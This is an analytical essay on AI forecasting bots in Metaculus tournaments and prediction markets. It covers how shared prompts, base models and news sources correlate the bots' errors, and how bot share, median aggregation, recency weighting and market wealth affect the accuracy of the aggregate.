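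Bots also share prompts and code. All 65 bots that Metaculus ranked against each other in spring 2026 used the same prompt, which has changed little since 2024. It includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo". This is usually right, but if it is too strong for some kind of question, all 65 bots will tend to underestimate change there. Metaculus also provides a template bot. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that several winners of the autumn 2025 tournament complained about how the template handles numerical questions. Any bot whose maker leaves that code unchanged has the same faults. Makers also borrow from each other. For example, nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, smooths its numerical forecasts with a method from another entrant's program.

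Many bots get their news through the same search service, AskNews. Metaculus's own bots mostly use it, GreeneiBot2 uses it alongside Perplexity and OpenAI's search, and the common combinations among the autumn 2025 winners also started with it. If AskNews misses an important article, many bots miss it together. Metaculus tested eleven bots with the same base model but different search arrangements, and found no differences in score beyond what chance could explain. The choice of service could still affect how correlated the bots' errors are, because two services can be equally good overall and fail on different questions.

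Some bots also use the crowd's forecasts as a source. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers from spring 2026, found that bots that looked up similar questions or markets tended to score higher, though the result wasn't significant after correction for the number of traits tested. One maker quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* found that combining base rates with market prices and community predictions helped more than clever prompting. When many bots do this, they all pick up any errors the crowd has made, which makes their errors more like each other's and more like those of the human forecasters they are supposed to be measured against.

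The leading bots have become more likely to share a base model. In early 2025, most entrants avoided OpenAI's o1 because of its cost, according to Wilson and Bash of Metaculus, even though a plain bot using o1 won that quarter's tournament. By autumn, nearly all surveyed bot makers were using frontier models. In the spring 2026 survey, the ten best-scoring respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4.

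This survey overrepresents successful bot makers because Metaculus required prizewinners to answer it. They made up 30 of the 48 makers analysed, or 62%, compared with 28% of all the owners who took part. Respondents could also name several models, so a bot with GPT-5.4 in its final ensemble may have used Claude or Grok as well. Of the 33 traits Metaculus tested, the use of GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a high score (0.42), but this correlation was also not significant after correction. The finding could still make bots more alike if next season's entrants read the results and copy the winners.

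### Whether scaffolds and private data help

Metaculus found in autumn 2025 that scaffolds made a much larger difference once most entrants had frontier models. Its best plain bot came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, when, for the first time, none of its own bots reached the top ten.

A bot can only outscore another with the same base model if their forecasts differ, so good scaffolds must make bots' forecasts differ to some extent. Scaffolds could also make forecasts more alike. If two bots find the same official document that settles a question, both will forecast close to the right answer, and this agreement is harmless. The overlap that matters is in the bots' remaining mistakes, and Metaculus's tournament reports don't show it because they compare scores.

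Metaculus has the forecasts needed to separate the effect of shared models from that of shared news. The eleven bots with the same base model but different search setups could show how similar errors remain when only the news changes, and the bots with the same prompt and news service could show how similar they remain when only the model changes. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone evaluating groups of AI agents report both how diverse the models are and how much the agents' evidence overlaps.

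The best evidence on fine-tuning comes from Mantic's own model. A three-way mix of that model, Gemini and GPT-5 scored best when the fine-tuned model had 56% of the weight. Adding it improved the score by about 2.7 points, while combining Gemini and GPT-5 without it gained at most 0.6 over the better of the two. A company with its own training questions can apparently produce forecasts that are both accurate and distinctive, although this is one company's test of a single model it built itself. Fine-tuning was rare in the early tournaments. According to Metaculus, only one of the thirteen bots with above-average scores whose makers answered a survey in late 2024 used any fine-tuning.

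Private information, such as a paid database or a company's internal sales figures, might make bots' forecasts differ even more, since shared training wouldn't give other models the same facts. None of the studies above tested this. Mantic's experiment couldn't have detected such an effect, because the research for each question was collected in advance.

Makers can also combine several base models inside one bot. The maker of nostreambot included Grok because its forecasts differ from those of the other models. In the spring 2026 survey, however, bots that mixed models scored no better than the rest, perhaps because some makers added weaker models. If every maker adopts the same blend of GPT-5, Gemini and Grok, the bots become more like each other, even though each one draws on a more diverse set of models.

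### Did the Metaculus crowd move towards the models?

Spiro's second study covered 179 questions that opened before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. For each question, Spiro compared the last Community Prediction before November 1, 2022 with the first after February 1, 2023 to see whether the prediction had moved towards the forecasts the three models gave in 2025.

Suppose the crowd forecast 40% before ChatGPT and 45% afterwards, the models forecast 70%, and the question resolved Yes. The crowd moved 5 points, the models were 30 points above its starting forecast, and the truth was 60 points above it. Across all the questions, the crowd's movement had a correlation of 0.20 with the gap between the models' forecasts and the crowd's starting forecasts. But a crowd that is learning about the world should move towards the truth anyway, and the models' forecasts tend to lie in that direction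 too. The calculation also subtracts the crowd's starting forecast from both its later forecast and the models' forecast, which creates some correlation by itself.

Spiro therefore used a regression to separate the two influences. Each point of distance from the truth was associated with 0.061 points of movement, and each point of distance from the models with 0.023. In the example, that is 3.7 points of movement associated with the truth and 0.7 with the models. The estimate for the models was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

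This is very weak evidence that the crowd ignored the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the movement associated with the models in the example could be anything from 0.8 points away from them to 2.2 points towards them. If the true effect equaled the estimate, a study this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but a standard calculation from the reported margin of error gives about 1,300.

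The timing is a bigger limitation. The "after" forecast usually dates from early February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when none of the three models in the study existed and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. At most, Spiro tested whether early ChatGPT users had moved the crowd towards the opinions of later models. Spiro also found no change in the variance of the Community Predictions across questions, but that doesn't show whether individual forecasts on a given question had become more alike.

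In the third study, Spiro grouped questions into five topics and calculated the average error in each for the models and for the crowd before and after ChatGPT's release. If forecasters were adopting the models' errors, the crowd's pattern of errors across topics should have become more like the models'.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models' average error | Crowd's average error before | Crowd's average error after |
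|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 points | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between the models' column and the crowd's was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 after. Spiro infers that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data, and that Metaculus users may have since started correcting for them.

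Five topics are far too few to support this conclusion. In Spiro's own test, a change of this size could easily occur by chance (p = 0.92). Excluding the technology topic lowers the earlier correlation from 0.87 to 0.55. Only eight technology questions come from the later period, so a single different outcome would change the technology average for that period by 12.5 points.

The shared outcome is a problem here too, and might explain the apparent reversal. If unusually few of the 16 earlier technology questions happened to resolve Yes, the crowd and the models would both appear too optimistic about technology even if they shared no bias. Spiro compared the same model averages with both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions in the table predate ChatGPT, so such luck would raise the earlier correlation much more than the later one.

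### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including the Pros on Metaculus's paid panel, use language models too, but it doesn't estimate how many do so or for what. A forecaster who asks a chatbot for the latest inflation figures may still form an independent opinion, while one who copies its probability is submitting the model's forecast by hand. In the spring 2026 tournament, the ten Pros could also read each other's forecasts and comments, so an argument that one Pro got from a chatbot could have influenced the other nine.

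*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on assisted forecasting. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed to give no forecasts.

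Participants with the good assistant had average errors 24% lower than the control group's, and those with the biased assistant had errors 28% lower. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted this comparison. Many participants answered far too low, possibly because they confused computing power with the price of Bitcoin. The biased assistant encouraged much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how either group would have compared with people working alone.

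Schoenegger and colleagues were concerned that an assistant might push people towards the same answer and so damage the accuracy of the group. They compared medians for each group, with errors expressed relative to the spread of errors in the control group:

| Group | Average individual error, without the Bitcoin question | Group median, all six questions | Group median, without the Bitcoin question |
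|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent harm to the group, which is fair for the six questions together. But without the Bitcoin question, the average individual improved by 29% while the error of the group median almost doubled, as we would expect if people had adopted the biased assistant's mistakes. The researchers also asked that assistant for its own forecasts, which were too high on all six questions. People who followed it may have avoided wild guesses but still erred in the same direction, so that taking the median couldn't cancel their errors.

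This reading needs some caution because Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the Bitcoin question only after seeing the results, which left five. Their description also leaves some doubt about whether they calculated the error of the median forecast or the median of the individual errors, and only the first measures a crowd's accuracy.

Individual errors were also less spread out in both assisted groups than in the control group on all six questions. On the question about commercial flights, for example, the spread was half as large as the control group's with the good assistant and a tenth as large with the biased one. This is consistent with people giving more similar answers, but it isn't a direct measure of diversity. Errors usually become less spread out as they get smaller, and the calculation ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low.

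No one seems to have directly measured how much AI-assisted forecasts differ from each other. In their August 2026 survey of the field, Xu and colleagues discuss this experiment and a preliminary pilot study of people working with AI, but they don't describe either as having measured this. A suitable experiment would include a group without AI and publish every participant's forecast, so that others could compare the direction of the errors as well as their size.

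Any such experiment would need current models, because the reasons for consulting one have changed. Schoenegger and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a no-information strategy, so a Metaculus user in 2023 had little to gain from copying it. It is harder to say the same of current models now that an AI agent has won the Metaculus Cup.

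## What happens to the aggregate's accuracy as the bot share grows?

Adding bots to a crowd can make its aggregate more accurate, make it less accurate, or help up to a certain share and do harm beyond it. The result depends on how large the bots' errors are compared with people's, how alike the bots are, and how often bots and people make the same mistakes. Simple algebra shows how these factors combine, but evidence from real forecasts is limited.

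### What a correlated crowd is worth

Suppose n forecasters are equally skilled. Each one's error is the gap between the forecast and the best probability the evidence would support. The errors average out to zero over many questions and have a variance of σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their mean forecast then has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

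If ρ is 0, this is σ²/n, and every new member helps. If ρ is 1, it is σ² however many people join. Setting the expression equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the number of independent forecasters who would do equally well:

effective number of forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, ten forecasters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. With a correlation of 0.77, the average that Spiro measured between language models, the limit is 1.3. Two such models are equivalent to 1.13 independent forecasters and ten to 1.26, so adding the second model provides almost half of the gain possible from averaging.

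These two correlations are only illustrations. The shared outcome probably inflates the 0.77, and the 0.2 comes from a range for human crowds that may not be comparable. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) makes a like-for-like comparison on a different task. People and 18 language models judged the same news headlines, some of which the researchers had altered by swapping, for example, "men" and "women". The researchers measured how often two judges were right and wrong on the same headlines, using a statistic that is 0 when the judges are unrelated and 1 at its maximum. It averaged 0.39 for pairs of people and 0.86 for pairs of models. This supports the assumption that models are more alike than people, but not the specific values of 0.77 and 0.2.

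### Mixing people and bots

If a fraction b of a large crowd consists of bots, the crowd's mean is b times the bots' mean plus (1 − b) times the people's mean. Within each group, individual quirks cancel and only the shared part of the error remains. Its variance is ρ_bσ_b² for the bots and ρ_hσ_h² for the humans. The variance of the combined mean is therefore:

b²ρ_bσ_b² + (1 − b)²ρ_hσ_h² + 2b(1 − b)ρ_cσ_bσ_h

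Here ρ_c is the correlation between a bot's error and a person's. The table below uses ρ_h = 0.2, ρ_b = 0.77 and ρ_c = 0.3, and sets the variance of one person's error to 1. The inputs are illustrative, and ρ_c in particular is a guess.

| Bot share | Bots' errors as large as people's | Half as large | 30% as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 0.255 | 0.184 | 0.160 |
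| 50% | 0.393 | 0.173 | 0.112 |
| 80% | 0.597 | 0.179 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.193 | 0.069 |

When bots are no more accurate than people, every increase in their share makes the aggregate less accurate, because it replaces varied errors with similar ones. If one person's typical error is 20 percentage points, for example, the crowd's typical error rises from 9 points with no bots to 12.5 with half bots and 17.5 with only bots. If the bots' errors are half as large as people's, the aggregate improves until bots make up about 54% of the crowd, where its typical error is about 8.3 points, and then gets worse. If the bots' errors are 30% as large, the aggregate improves with every increase in their share.

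The first few bots reduce the variance if ρ_cσ_b is smaller than ρ_hσ_h, which with these inputs means that the bots' errors must be less than two-thirds the size of people's. The bots' similarity to each other matters once they make up a larger share of the crowd, but not at this stage, because the formula multiplies it by b², which is tiny when b is small. An all-bot crowd is the best option only if the bots' errors are less than about 39% the size of people's.

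Equally skilled bots can still help if they make different mistakes from people. If the correlation between bot and human errors (ρ_c) is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best bot share is 13%, which lowers the variance from 0.200 to 0.187. Above 26%, the crowd would do better with no bots.

The optimum of 54% is very sensitive to the assumptions. If ρ_b were 0.5, an all-bot crowd with half-sized errors would have a variance of 0.125, lower than any mixture. The inputs may also depend on each other. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jeddi and colleagues which found that more accurate language models also tend to agree more with human aggregates. If better bots have errors more like people's, mixing helps less. With half-sized errors and a ρ_c of 0.39, close to the highest value these inputs allow, no mixture beats an all-bot crowd, and the gain over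 a human crowd is less than 0.01.

Small crowds gain more from adding a bot. If three people forecast a question and an equally skilled bot joins them, the variance falls from 0.467 to 0.438, even with ρ_c at 0.3. With five people the bot makes almost no difference, and with ten it raises the variance slightly, from 0.280 to 0.289. A bot is therefore most useful on questions that few people answer.

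The formula also leaves out constant bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. The three models in Spiro's study put the chance of a Yes about 11 percentage points too high on average. If such models made up half of an otherwise unbiased crowd, its mean would be 5.5 points too high, which adds about 0.003 to the Brier score. This increase is small, but it grows with the square of the bots' share.

The calculation also holds the correlations fixed as the bot share changes, but in a live crowd they might change with it. Spiro notes earlier findings that just seeing other people's predictions can reduce the diversity of opinion and make the aggregate worse, and describes an AI assistant as a new kind of influence that many people consult privately. If chatbots raised the correlation between people's errors from 0.2 to 0.3, the variance of an all-human crowd would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. In the first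 column of the table, a bot share of about 32% would raise the variance by the same amount.

### When the aggregate is a median

Metaculus uses a median for yes/no questions, and a median responds to bots differently from a mean. Suppose every bot's forecast is higher than every human's. Half of all forecasts must lie below the median, and only people's forecasts are down there, so the median sits at this point in the human distribution:

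percentile = 50% ÷ (1 − b)

When bots make up 20% of the crowd, the median forecast moves from the middle of the human forecasts to their 62.5th percentile. At 40%, it moves to the 83rd. At 50%, it has passed every human forecast, and above 50% it is always a bot's forecast.

The next table shows what this means if people's forecasts are spread evenly between 20% and 60%.

| Bot share | Median | Mean, if bots say 70% | Mean, if bots say 95% |
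|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 45% | 46% | 51% |
| 40% | 53% | 52% | 62% |
| 60% | the bots' forecast | 58% | 73% |

While bots are in the minority, the median is the same whether they forecast 70% or 95%. The median therefore protects well against a few wild forecasts, such as those from a malfunctioning bot, but much less well against a large group that agrees. Once that group makes up more than half the crowd, everyone else's forecasts stop affecting the median, though they still affect the mean.

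Bots can also set the median without being a majority if their forecasts fall within the human range. Suppose they all forecast 50%, which is higher than three-quarters of the people's forecasts in this example. Once bots make up a third of the crowd, the people below 50% are only half of all forecasters, so the median is 50%. It stays there as more bots join. If the bots all forecast 44%, which is higher than 60% of the people's forecasts, a share of one-sixth is enough. The two bots that joined Alex, Bailey and Cedar set the median in the same way, with Alex's forecast still above theirs.

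Real bots don't all give the same forecast, so they would have less control over the median than these figures show, though the gap shrinks as their forecasts become more alike. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the bots' forecast is better than the human median it replaces, but the aggregate loses the same amount of independence either way.

### Why frequent updates count for more

According to Metaculus's FAQ, the Community Prediction uses only each person's latest forecast. Metaculus numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. Metaculus chose this form so that on a question with N forecasters, roughly √N of them have to update before the aggregate changes substantially.

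The weighting strongly favors recent forecasts. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has 5.4% of the total weight, the newest ten have 43%, and the newest 13 have 53%. The oldest 20 together have about 0.2%. If an aggregate included 13 bots that updated often enough to always be the most recent, they would be 13% of the crowd but hold more than half the weight, so the median would always fall within the range of their forecasts.

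Metaculus lets forecasters "reaffirm" a forecast by entering it again unchanged, and a bot could do this every hour. People are more likely to forget. By default, the site withdraws a forecast that its owner hasn't updated or reaffirmed within 10% of the question's lifetime, or about five weeks on a year-long question. If a question has 90 people and 10 bots, and half of the people ignore the reminder email while the bots keep reaffirming, the bots' share of standing forecasts rises from 10% to 18%, before any weighting for recency.

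Bots that forecast only once would instead lose influence over time. The seasonal bot tournament allows this, so adding its entrants to an aggregate might give them very little influence on a long question where people keep updating. Bots that update often could also improve accuracy. Newer forecasts get more weight because they can take account of recent news, and a bot that checks the news every hour may react before most people do. But a bot that reaffirms its forecast without doing new research gets the extra weight without adding new information.

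All of this applies only where Metaculus includes bots in an aggregate, which it doesn't do by default. Even there, the number of bots would be a poor measure of their influence.

### Evidence from crowds made only of bots

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament provides the most direct evidence on how a bot crowd's accuracy changes with size. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered, then built each team from the top of that ranking and scored it on the 99 questions that the Pros had answered. Teams of two to ten bots all outscored the top bot by a similar margin, and larger teams did worse. The team of four scored best, but the differences between the first ten sizes were too noisy to rank them.

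The effective-number formula implies roughly this pattern for highly correlated forecasters, with an improvement from the second bot and very little after that. At a correlation of 0.77, the second bot lowers the error variance by about 11%, and the next eight together lower it by another 10%. But the data are so noisy that many other correlations would fit equally well.

The decline beyond ten bots more likely came from the order in which Metaculus added the bots than from their similarity. Metaculus added the most skilled first, so a team of 50 had a lower average skill than a team of five. Similarity alone can't produce the decline. If all the bots were equally skilled and equally correlated, adding one could never raise the variance of their mean, however strong the correlation.

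The larger teams also had a different mix of bots. Metaculus's own 62 bots all used the same prompt, and only one finished in the top twenty, so the larger teams contained many more of them. To isolate the effect of size, Metaculus could draw many random teams of each size from bots of similar skill and compare their average scores.

Human crowds seem to behave differently. In *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus data, small teams of the most accomplished forecasters usually did worse than the full Community Prediction, and the teams improved as they grew. This may be because people's errors are less alike than bots', so each new person improves the aggregate more. But the two analyses used different questions and drew on pools with different ranges of skill, so the contrast is only suggestive.

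Peng and colleagues found a similar limit on the value of extra models. They selected 70 models from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects forecasts from many language models, in 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 questions. They tested whether a combination of weaker models could match the best model in its group, using half of the questions to learn the weights and the other half to test them. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups. The figure was 12 with three models and 11 with four or five.

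These are the best combinations, chosen after seeing the results. Among all 1,121 eligible pairs, only 28% matched the best model with learned weights, and 6% did with equal weights. Peng and colleagues also report that 66% of pairs beat both of their own members with equal weights, and 96% did with learned weights. Averaging two models therefore usually helps, but the benefit depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

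### Weights that reflect how models err

If similar bots weaken a crowd, a platform could give each of them less weight. Douven tested this idea in a study of 15 language models. He trained two kinds of aggregator on 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 newer ones. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and the other was a small neural network.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
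|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |

Douven concludes that a crowd of language models can be wise if the aggregator exploits the differences between their errors. The learned weights partly support this. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the aggregate. A model that errs consistently and differently from the others can be useful with a negative weight, but a mean or median cannot assign one.

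A constant 50% forecast would score 0.25. The mean, the median and the neural network all did worse than that, and the logistic regression did only slightly better. Some of the improvement may have come from making less extreme forecasts. Douven found that a much simpler formula, which uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243. That formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes.

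The learned aggregators were also better than the mean at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, so hedging doesn't fully explain their advantage. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the logistic regression assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 63% of the time and the neural network 66%, while the mean did no better than chance. But the logistic regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

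The models in this study also had no access to news, which makes them much weaker than current tournament bots. Douven trained the weights on questions whose answers some models may have seen, and he acknowledges that the weights might not be stable with cleaner data. Bot makers also regularly replace their base models, so weights that a platform learned from one season's errors may not suit the next season's bots.

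### Combining human and AI forecasts

Studies that compare an all-human crowd with an all-AI crowd cover only the two ends of the range. In a 2024 experiment that Douven discusses, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 language models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference from a crowd of 925 people. With 31 questions, the experiment could have missed a meaningful difference. Even if the two crowds are equally accurate, a mixture of them may not be. In the column of the first table where bots' errors are half as large, the two ends are almost equal (0.200 and 0.193), yet an even mixture is better than both.

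Abels and Lenaerts did test mixtures, using their headlines. Their main comparison was between groups of eight:

| Group of eight | Simple average | Weights learned for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% correct | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Models with high benchmark scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and models with high benchmark scores | 67.8% | 81.3% |

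Abels and Lenaerts conclude that crowds mixing people and models outperform crowds of only people or only models under both simple and weighted averaging, but for simple averaging this holds only with the stronger models. Adding people to those models improved the simple average by 2.4 percentage points, while adding people to randomly chosen models made it slightly worse. With weights learned separately for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity, both mixed groups beat the groups of only people or only models.

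The study is encouraging for mixed crowds, but its task was not forecasting. The genuine headlines had already appeared in the press, so some models may have read them in training. The researchers varied group size from 2 to 16 but didn't vary the proportion of models independently of size, so their results can't show which proportion is best.

A forecasting tournament on new business ventures produced a less favourable result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the model achieved alone. Pooling every human and every model also did worse than Gemini alone. We would expect this when one forecaster is much better than the rest. For example, if two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the simple average of their forecasts beats the better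 forecaster only if the other's errors are less than about 46% larger.

Beating the best individual is a demanding standard, though, because nobody knows in advance which forecaster that will be. A platform needs to know whether a mixed crowd beats the crowd it would otherwise have, and some evidence from real forecasts suggests that it can. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built an early forecasting system with news search and found that averaging its forecasts with the crowd's gave a better Brier score than either had alone.

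Models can also use the human forecast as an input. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Schoenegger and colleagues found that showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17–28%. The human crowd evidently had information that the models lacked. But a bot that has moved towards the crowd's forecast has less to add to the aggregate. In the formula, its σ_b falls while its ρ_c rises.

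Metaculus's spring 2026 results suggest that a mixture of its top bots and its paid experts would have done well. The Pro team outscored the main bot team on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, and the bot team's average head-to-head score was only −1.25. The two teams were about equally accurate but clearly disagreed on many questions. Under logarithmic scoring, the average of two probabilities always scores at least as well as the average of their two scores, so an equal blend of the teams would have scored no worse than −0.63 against the Pros. The more the teams disagreed, the better the blend would have done. Metaculus's published analysis compares the teams only with each other, so the blend's actual score is unknown.

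No published study appears to have varied the share of bots in a live crowd and measured the effect on its accuracy. Metaculus stores every forecast, so it could partly test this by recalculating old aggregates with different numbers of bots. This would replace the guesses in the formula with measured errors and show how often a median or a recency weight lets bots determine the aggregate. It would not show how people react to bots. If bots discourage casual forecasters from taking part, or if people copy an aggregate that bots have moved, the archived human forecasts would not represent the human forecasts in a crowd with more bots.

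## Do market prices correct for many similar bots?

Metaculus leaves bots out of its median by default. A prediction market can't leave them out of its price, but it differs from a poll in two ways that could limit the damage from similar bots. Traders with more money have more influence on the price, and anyone who spots an error in it can profit by betting against it.

A bot's influence on a market price depends on how much money it has, so the number of bots doesn't matter in itself. If the owner of a bot with $1,000 splits the money among a hundred identical copies, together the copies bet about as much as the original did and move the price by about the same amount. In a poll that counts everyone equally, they would have a hundred times the original bot's weight. Markets have more trouble correcting for a group of bots that has a lot of money and makes the same mistake.

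### The case for self-correction

Suppose many bots misread a contract's rules and push the price of Yes to 70 cents, when a careful reader would put the chance at 50%. That reader can buy No for 30 cents and get back 50 cents on average. Her purchases push the price of Yes down, and on average the bots' owners lose the money she gains. Unlike in a poll, where the bots would outvote her, she can stake as much as she can afford, and a larger error gives her a larger reward for correcting it.

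*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that this happens. Crane and Strumpf used anonymised trading records that Kalshi supplied for the month before the 2024 US election. Half of the traders were under 30 and 86% were men, which critics had taken as a reason to distrust the prices. People who made a single trade seemed to bet on the candidate they wanted, and put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. Crane and Strumpf conclude that this active, profit-seeking minority set the price.

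They also report that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the leading polling models. In the national race, four markets had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the race had only one outcome. The markets gave Donald Trump a higher chance than the models did, so they were bound to score better once he won.

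The study also doesn't settle what would happen with bots. In 2024 the casual traders had the bias, and the active traders had most of the money. If the active traders were bots that shared an error, people with much less money would have to correct it.

### When a shared error survives

Trading doesn't remove an error if the people who could profit from it don't know about it. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. The error was absent when the markets opened but appeared within a day as other people traded, even in markets where the person concerned never placed a bet.

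Much of the correction came late, from the person who knew how the thesis was going. Orders from people who created markets about their own lives accounted for 38% of the eventual movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for creators of markets about outside events. The markets used play money and typically had only nine other traders, so we can't assume that the same error would persist on Kalshi. But bots could share a similar error on any question where the decisive facts aren't online.

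Thin markets correct slowly even when the information is available. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random trades in 817 markets to shift their prices. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. An outside source would be less useful in a market full of bots if traders checked the price against a forecast from a language model similar to the bots' own.

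Real money doesn't guarantee a quick correction either. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives. The contracts attracted less than $250,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's polling model scored 0.192 on these races and Kalshi scored 0.241 (lower is better). According to Crane and Strumpf, a trader who followed the model would have made money against the market.

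Trading costs allow small pricing errors to persist. In Kalshi's inflation market, described earlier, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents. A trader who put the chance between 28% and 32% could not expect to profit from buying either. A fee of one cent per contract would widen that range to between 27% and 33%.

Traders must also wait for their money. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. A buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year, so few people had much reason to push the price to 99 cents. Paying interest on locked money reduces this problem. Kalshi pays interest on traders' collateral, and Polymarket has introduced a 4% reward for some long-dated positions.

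Now suppose similar bots push the price of a contract that resolves in a year, moving it from 50 to 52 cents. Someone who buys No at 48 cents expects to gain 2 cents. That is again a return of about 4.2% for a year's wait, but this time with an even chance of losing the whole stake. The same expected gain over a week would be far more attractive. For this reason, FutureSearch's *Find Profitable Prediction Market Trades*, a guide for the company's users, recommends ranking trades by annualised return. If people and bots follow this advice, small shared errors will last longest on questions about the distant future.

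Bots could also drive away the traders who would correct their errors. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices can't be perfectly informative if information is costly, because nobody would earn anything by gathering it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) applies the point to prediction markets, where informed traders can make money only if some mispricing remains. If bots remove most of the easy errors, people who check contracts by hand will find fewer worth trading and may give up, which would leave fewer people to notice when the bots all make the same mistake.

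### How wealth determines the price

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a simple market in which everyone uses the Kelly criterion. This is a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of a trader's wealth. A trader who believes the probability is p, when the price is m and p is higher, spends this fraction of her wealth on Yes:

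(p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

If p is lower than m, she spends (m − p) ÷ m of her wealth on No. When all traders do this, supply and demand balance at a price equal to the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

For example, suppose bots have $60 and put the chance of Yes at 70%, while people have $40 and put it at 50%. The price is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50, or 62 cents. At this price, the bots spend 21% of their money, $12.63, on Yes, and the people spend 19% of theirs, $7.74, on No. Each side gets about 20.4 contracts, so every Yes has a matching No. The price is the same whether the $60 belongs to one bot or a thousand.

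If the event happens, the bots end up with $67.74 and the people with $32.26. The bots' share of the wealth rises from 60% to about 68%. If each group then gave the next question the same probability it gave this one, the price would be 63.5 cents. If the event doesn't happen, the bots' share falls to 47%.

In general, a trader's wealth after a question resolves equals her previous wealth times the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, with each trader's wealth in place of the initial belief in her forecasts. Over many questions, money moves to the traders who have forecast best.

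Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that, over any series of questions, the market's total logarithmic loss (the sum of −ln of the probability it gave to each outcome) exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. If people start with 40% of the wealth and are the best forecasters, the market's total loss exceeds theirs by at most 0.92, however many questions there are. This is a strong argument for markets over simple averages of forecasts, which have no such guarantee.

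But the guarantee only compares the market with its own traders. If they all share an error, the best trader has it too. The guarantee also limits only the total loss over the series, so most of that loss could fall on one important question.

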